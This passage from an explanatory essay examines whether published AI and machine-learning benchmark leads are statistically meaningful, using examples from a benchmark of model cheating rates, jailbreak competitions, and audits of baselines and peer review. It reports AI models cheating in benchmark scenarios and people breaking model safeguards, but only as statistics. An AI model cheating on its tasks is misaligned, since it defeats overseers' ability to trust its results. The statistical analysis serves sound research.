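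The table combines these limits as if the two models' results were independent. A gap that is larger than the threshold in the third column is significant no matter how the cheating was distributed.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap needed in the worst case | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Sol | 0.3 points | 2.7 points | no |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 13.4 | no |
| Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | 10.0 | 16.0 | no |
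| Weakest Gemini 4 model (19.5%) and Grok 4.7 | 31.4 | 25.5 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 27.8 | no |
| Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 19.4 | yes |

Some gaps marked "no" may still be real, because the worst case rarely occurs. The tracker's interval for Opus 5.5, which Faisal gives as 1.2% to 7.8%, is much narrower than it would be in the worst case. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. A model that cheated a fifth of the time in five scenarios and never in the other 20 would have nearly the same average (4.0%) and standard error (1.6 points).

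Astra's cheating rate is 3.3 points lower than that of Opus 5.5, whose score has an uncertainty of 1.7 points. If all of Astra's cheating came from one scenario, the difference would need to be about 3.7 points to be significant. Astra's 0.8% lies below the whole interval for Opus 5.5, but that doesn't establish that Astra is better, because Astra's own score is also uncertain. Astra also has the lowest score of 20 models, and a score singled out for being the lowest is probably slightly too low.

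The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon is probably unresolved too. If Neon cheated a fifth of the time in ten scenarios, the threshold would be 5.1 points, which is more than the 3.9-point gap. The ten-point improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more likely to be real. It would narrowly exceed its threshold if Opus 5 cheated half the time in seven scenarios.

Astra's lead over Sol (0.8% against 1.1%) is much too small to establish. Even if every run were independent, a difference of this size would need about 8,000 runs per model to reach statistical significance. Grading mistakes also matter at rates this low. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would score 1.0% and rank behind Astra.

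The tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 fits the sandbox result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so two quite different tests have found no clear difference between that model and Opus 5.5. Neither test shows that the two are equally safe, because they could cheat in different scenarios and still have the same average.

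Scenarios that share an environment may also resemble one another. If they always gave the same result, the test would have 11 independent units instead of 25, and the standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large. The weakest Gemini 4 model's lead over Grok could then be due to chance, but the seven best models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, would still be clearly ahead of the two worst.

A paired comparison could settle some of the closer cases. Every model faces the same 25 scenarios, so a reader can subtract one model's rate from the other's in each scenario and apply the clustered formula to the differences. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, which is enough for a rougher version with 11 differences.

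The same correction applies to very large tests. Gray Swan runs public competitions to break models' safeguards, and the tracker lists 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, or about 219,000 per model. That would be enough to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% if every attempt were independent. But the 157,308 successful attempts came from only 1,179 people, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds a working attack can use it again. Standard errors for these success rates should therefore group attempts by person, just as those for the cheating benchmark should group runs by scenario.

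## How often published tables fail these checks, and what peer review catches

The tables in the earlier sections were chosen to illustrate problems, so they can't show how common those problems are. To measure that, researchers have to apply the same check to many papers, as several have done for machine learning in general. The evidence on AI safety is thinner. Two large reviews describe how safety benchmarks measure and report results, but neither counts how many bold numbers have leads too small to show a real difference.

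### Safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand and found that 198 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer. The scores typically come without confidence intervals, though the review gives no count. Benchmark authors who try to reduce uncertainty mostly try to improve the judging, for example by having several judges vote. This is worthwhile, since a biased judge produced most of o1's apparent lead over Claude on StrongREJECT, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which prompts happen to be in the test.

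Readers could often calculate the missing error bars. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is a simple pass or fail rate, so the standard formula applies. Yu and colleagues criticise such rates because they don't measure how serious each failure is. They also point out that 186 benchmarks (89%) use a fixed set of items, which makes improvements hard to tell from noise if nobody records what else varied. But fixed items allow paired comparisons if researchers keep the individual results.

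In a table in the review itself, Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would see a harmful answer. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are, but two of the four results don't follow from the numbers beside them.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
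| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Swapping the two shares of requests reproduces both printed results, so two cells in one column are probably in the wrong order. The general point still holds, because similar refusal rates lead to very different exposure. But a reader can't tell from the table which of the two categories is the larger problem.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and compares how their metrics are defined. An attack success rate may count every successful jailbreak, count only distinct strategies, or grade severity. A "safety score" can mean leaking no forbidden information on one benchmark and a weighted average of medical judgements on another. XSTest's two opposite uses are therefore part of a wider pattern, although Solanke did not count how often the definitions conflict.

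The catalogue also lists benchmarks that produce several metrics from almost the same test. NESSiE, for example, reports how often a model withholds forbidden information, how often it provides permitted information, and how often it does both. If a method leads in all three columns, those leads are not three independent results.

### Machine learning at large

Only 16% of papers that introduce a language-model benchmark use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, which 29 experts reviewed using a questionnaire. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites the 16% as the share that ran any statistical tests. But the 16% also includes papers that report error bars without running a test, so the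 share that ran tests may be lower.

The figure is approximate. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means two experts would give the same answer about 76% of the time. Even if the experts had missed as many papers with error bars or tests as they found, two thirds of the papers would have neither. The rate may differ for papers that propose a safety method, because all the papers reviewed introduce benchmarks, and only about 8% of those benchmarks concern alignment.

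Significance tests seem to be more common in research on search engines, but corrections for multiple tests are rare. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False*, an informal blog post, checked 64 papers from SIGIR 2025, a conference on information retrieval. Of the 63 papers with repeated comparisons, 25 tested for significance, and two of the 25 corrected for the number of tests.

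Other audits went further and re-examined the numbers. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) studied offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to cooperate from recorded data. They took the averages and standard deviations printed in four papers and used t-tests to compare the highest score on each dataset with the others. The table shows how often each paper's own method scored significantly higher than every other method.

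| Proposed method | Datasets | Alone at the top |
|---|---|---|
| OMAC | 12 | 1 |
| OMIGA | 24 | 3 |
| OMAR | 12 | 2 |
| CFCQL | 32 | 10 |

The total is 16 of 80, or 20%, assuming the number missing from the sentence about OMAC is "one", the most likely reading. The other 64 are not all ties, because Formanek and colleagues call a method "equivalent to SOTA" (state of the art) whenever the test finds no significant difference. One dataset from the OMIGA paper, on controlling a simulated ant, shows how large a difference that label can cover.

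| Method | Average reward ± standard deviation | OMIGA's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMIGA | 2,055 ± 2 | | |
| MAICQ | 2,050 ± 12 | 5 | −9 to 20 |
| MACQL | 1,042 ± 2,022 | 1,013 | about −1,500 to 3,500 |

MAICQ is close to OMIGA for practical purposes. MACQL averages half the reward, but its five training runs varied so much that its difference from OMIGA isn't significant either. With equal spreads, a lead has to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant with five runs per method, and 0.9 with ten. So the audit shows that most of these leads were not established, but it doesn't show that the methods were equally good.

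Formanek and colleagues found stronger evidence of a problem when they trained simple baselines on the original datasets. On 35 of 47 datasets, a simple baseline matched or beat the best published result. In some of these cases we also can't tell which method is better, but in others the baseline is clearly better. On one dataset from the strategy game StarCraft, the best published score was 8.25 on a scale of 0 to 20, and a simple baseline scored 12.36. The researchers copied the published scores instead of rerunning those methods, which is usually risky, but they matched the data and game settings to each paper.

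Inconsistent baselines may explain part of this. All five papers in Formanek and colleagues' case study compared a new method with a baseline called "MACQL" or something similar, but the implementations differed and only one paper released the full code. When they tested two algorithms that could both be called MACQL, each outperformed the other on a different StarCraft map.

### Outdated baselines in 885 papers

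Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, looked for weak baselines on a much larger scale, using language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Graph learning trains models on networks, such as the bonds in a molecule or the links between papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for the same method.

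"Significantly" has an unusual meaning here, because many results come without a measure of spread.

| Results with a standard deviation | Rule for a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Both | Welch's t-test at the 5% level |
| Only one | The other score lies outside its 95% interval |
| Neither | The scores are unequal |

Under the last rule, 81.3% counts as significantly better than 81.2%, however small the test set. No rule could have determined significance without a reported spread, but counting these cases separately would show how much the 67.1% depends on them. About one in five recent papers reports few or no standard deviations.

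The comparison also picks the best of many published scores. If ten other papers have run the same baseline equally well, each with the same standard error, there is a 14% chance that at least one of their scores is significantly better than a given paper's. Ritzert found a better earlier score for 16.8% of individual results, which is not far above that. A paper with dozens of baseline results could easily have one such case by chance.

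The size of the gaps is better evidence that many baselines are too weak. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half the distance to the best result on record. On Peptides-struct, a molecular dataset, a simple older network is now the best method, although the dataset's original paper reported a much worse score for it. The extraction software may also have missed some cases. In ten papers checked by hand, 99.2% of the results it extracted were correct, but it missed 36% of the eligible results.

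### The NeurIPS question about error bars

Some conferences now ask authors whether they report uncertainty. The NeurIPS author template (2026) includes a checklist of 16 questions, and the conference rejects papers that omit it. Question 7 is whether the paper reports suitable, correctly defined error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a short justification.

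A "yes" requires error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support the main claims. Authors should state how they calculated the error bars, which sources of variation the bars cover, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them. The guidelines also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates, which is a common risk in safety tables with rates near zero.

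Authors could therefore answer "yes" in all of these situations:

- The bars show one standard error, and the new method's lead is too small to be significant.
- The bars show the spread over three training seeds and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.
- A test shows that the new method beats the untrained model, but nobody tested its lead over the strongest competitor.

Answering "no" isn't usually grounds for rejection either. The template's example of a good reason for a "no" is that error bars would take too much computing power. That makes sense for a large training run, but it is a weak reason for a test of 250 prompts, where the standard formula can calculate error bars without extra runs.

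Other questions cover how the authors chose their settings and whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts, which could reveal a selection effect. But the checklist has no question about how much tuning each baseline received or what the bold type means. Error bars don't correct for a badly tuned baseline. In graph learning, the share of papers with standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, then stalled, yet outdated baselines are still common.

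### What gets past reviewers

Bianchi and colleagues audited 2,500 papers that had passed peer review, and their GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it flagged a potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that might change a result or its interpretation. Reviewers may have caught few or many other mistakes in these papers, but it is hard to know because readers normally see only the errors that survive review.

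The checker also misses mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them overall and 62% of those in tables and figures. If planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones, correcting for false alarms and missed errors raises the estimate for tables and figures from about four errors per ten papers to about six.

Language models can find many errors cheaply. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check whether those that didn't identify planted errors were correct. An author might therefore have to sort through about 50 comments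 per paper without knowing how many are worth reading.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. This weakness matters for comparison tables, where the most serious problem may be missing information, such as the number of attempts it took to produce the best row. These tests date from March to June 2026, so newer models may do better.

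Neither study measured how many of the same errors human reviewers would catch. Some reviewers do notice weak comparisons. Williams reports that only one of five papers he reviewed for a recent leading conference compared models satisfactorily.

Reviewers judge whether a paper as a whole is good enough to publish, so a paper can be accepted without anyone recalculating its tables. NeurIPS describes appendices as "optional reading" for reviewers, yet lets authors put the evidence for their checklist answers there. The conference doesn't generally require code, so reviewers may be unable to reproduce a number even if they have time. Many safety benchmarks have had no formal review. Solanke reports that 36% are available only as preprints, but the catalogue lists 46 such benchmarks out of 195, or 24%. The higher figure probably excludes benchmarks whose venue is unknown.

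Reviewers can also inflate published leads by favoring clear wins. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) notes that leading venues typically expect a new method to win clearly. If a method's true lead is one standard error and reviewers accept only papers with a significant win, the accepted papers will report an average lead of 2.5 standard errors, even when every author tests the method once and reports the result honestly.

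### Tests, intervals or Bayesian comparisons

Researchers who agree that tables need a measure of uncertainty disagree about which one to use. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) argue that machine learning should abandon significance tests. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the methods are equally good, but readers usually want to know how probable it is that one is better, given the results. Even people who campaign for better testing confuse the two. The SIGIR post, for example, wrongly describes a test as computing the probability that there is no difference (the null hypothesis).

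Benavoli and colleagues also argue that no two methods are exactly equal, so a large enough test will find a significant difference between any pair. They compared two simple classifiers on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 results and 0.048 with 100, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The estimated difference was less than one percentage point, so the significant result had little practical importance.

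Williams also recommends Bayesian comparison. The researcher first chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, then calculates the probability that the true difference lies inside that range, above it or below it. If one of the three probabilities reaches 95%, the researcher accepts that conclusion. Otherwise the comparison is undecided.

In the constructed example from the first section, method A led method B by four points on 250 prompts. The prompts on which they disagreed split either 14 to 4 or 20 to 10 in A's favor. If differences under one point don't matter and all true differences are equally plausible beforehand, the approximate probabilities are as follows.

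| Disagreements | A better by more than 1 point | Difference under 1 point | B better by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 20 to 10 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

As with McNemar's test, we conclude that A is better in the first case and leave the second unresolved. But the second row is much more useful than "not significant" because it shows that A is probably better and that the methods are unlikely to be equivalent.

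The Bayesian approach still requires arbitrary choices. Benavoli and colleagues object that the 5% significance level has no principled basis, but neither does the 95% probability required for a Bayesian decision. The researcher must also choose the range of differences to treat as negligible. One percentage point may be negligible when accuracy is 75%, as Williams notes, but it is a fifth of all errors when accuracy is 95%. When the attack success rate is 2%, it is half of all successful attacks.

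Williams's version for right-or-wrong answers defines the region by the share of disagreements that favour each method, not by the difference in their scores. A split of 20 to 10 therefore gives the same result on 250 prompts, where the lead is four percentage points, as on 100,000, where it is 0.01 points. Readers who care about the score should define the region in percentage points.

Confidence intervals avoid much of the criticism of p-values because they show both the size of a difference and its uncertainty. They are also the easiest of the three for most readers to calculate. They can still encourage yes-or-no thinking, since people treat the end of an error bar as a sharp cutoff. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* suggests bars that fade out beyond the 95% interval.

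### Results just under 0.05

A p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence, whichever method researchers prefer. Berrar derived formulas for the chance that a significant result will be significant in the same direction when the experiment is repeated with new data. For p-values just under 0.05, that chance is only slightly above 50%. This conclusion comes from mathematics and simulations, not from a count of real replications.

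If the true lead equals the observed lead, and the observed lead only just reaches the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a repeat will be significant half the time. Under the same assumption, if the lead is z standard errors, the chance that a repeat is significant is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z − 1.96.

| Original p-value | Lead in standard errors | Chance that a repeat is significant |
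|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 0.003 | 2.97 | 84% |
| 0.0003 | 3.62 | 95% |

Berrar recommends a p-value threshold of 0.003 for a replication probability of about 95%, while the simple calculation requires 0.0003. Berrar's formulas cover different designs, such as comparisons of two classifiers across many datasets, so the thresholds need not match. Both are too lenient if the original lead was inflated because someone selected it for being large.

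A repeat experiment that misses significance doesn't show that the first result was wrong. If the true lead is 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments will miss significance at the 5% level. Combining the data from both experiments is better than counting one success and one failure. A stricter threshold would reduce false claims but make real improvements harder to establish on the small benchmarks common in safety research.

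### Whether a field can progress with noisy tables

A field may advance even if many of its published benchmark leads are uncertain. Researchers often have to choose a method before a conclusive test exists, and the method with the higher score is more likely to be better. If later work builds on many such choices, the good ones can outweigh the bad.

Suppose each new method is equally likely to be better or worse than the current one, by one standard error of the measured difference. Researchers who always adopt the higher-scoring method gain 68% as much as researchers who know the true scores. Those who wait for a significant lead gain only 17% as much, because they reject most real improvements. But these results assume that errors favour neither method. The last column shows the results if weak tuning of the current method adds two standard errors to every new method's lead.

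| Rule for adopting a new method | Gain with fair comparisons | Gain with a weak baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Its score is higher | 68% | 16% |
| Its score is significantly higher | 17% | 68% |

With a weak baseline, researchers who follow the higher score adopt nearly every new method, including most of those that make things worse. The significance threshold happens to cancel most of this bias. Random noise therefore harms progress much less than comparisons that consistently favour the new method, the problem that both Ritzert and Formanek and colleagues found. Formanek and colleagues still say that most contributions to their field are valuable. A new method can contain a useful idea even if its table exaggerates the benefit.

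The calculation also gives equal weight to a harmful change and a missed improvement. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing what to try next, since another experiment can correct a bad choice, but less so for a company replacing the safeguards on a public model, where switching to a weaker safeguard could harm people before anyone notices.
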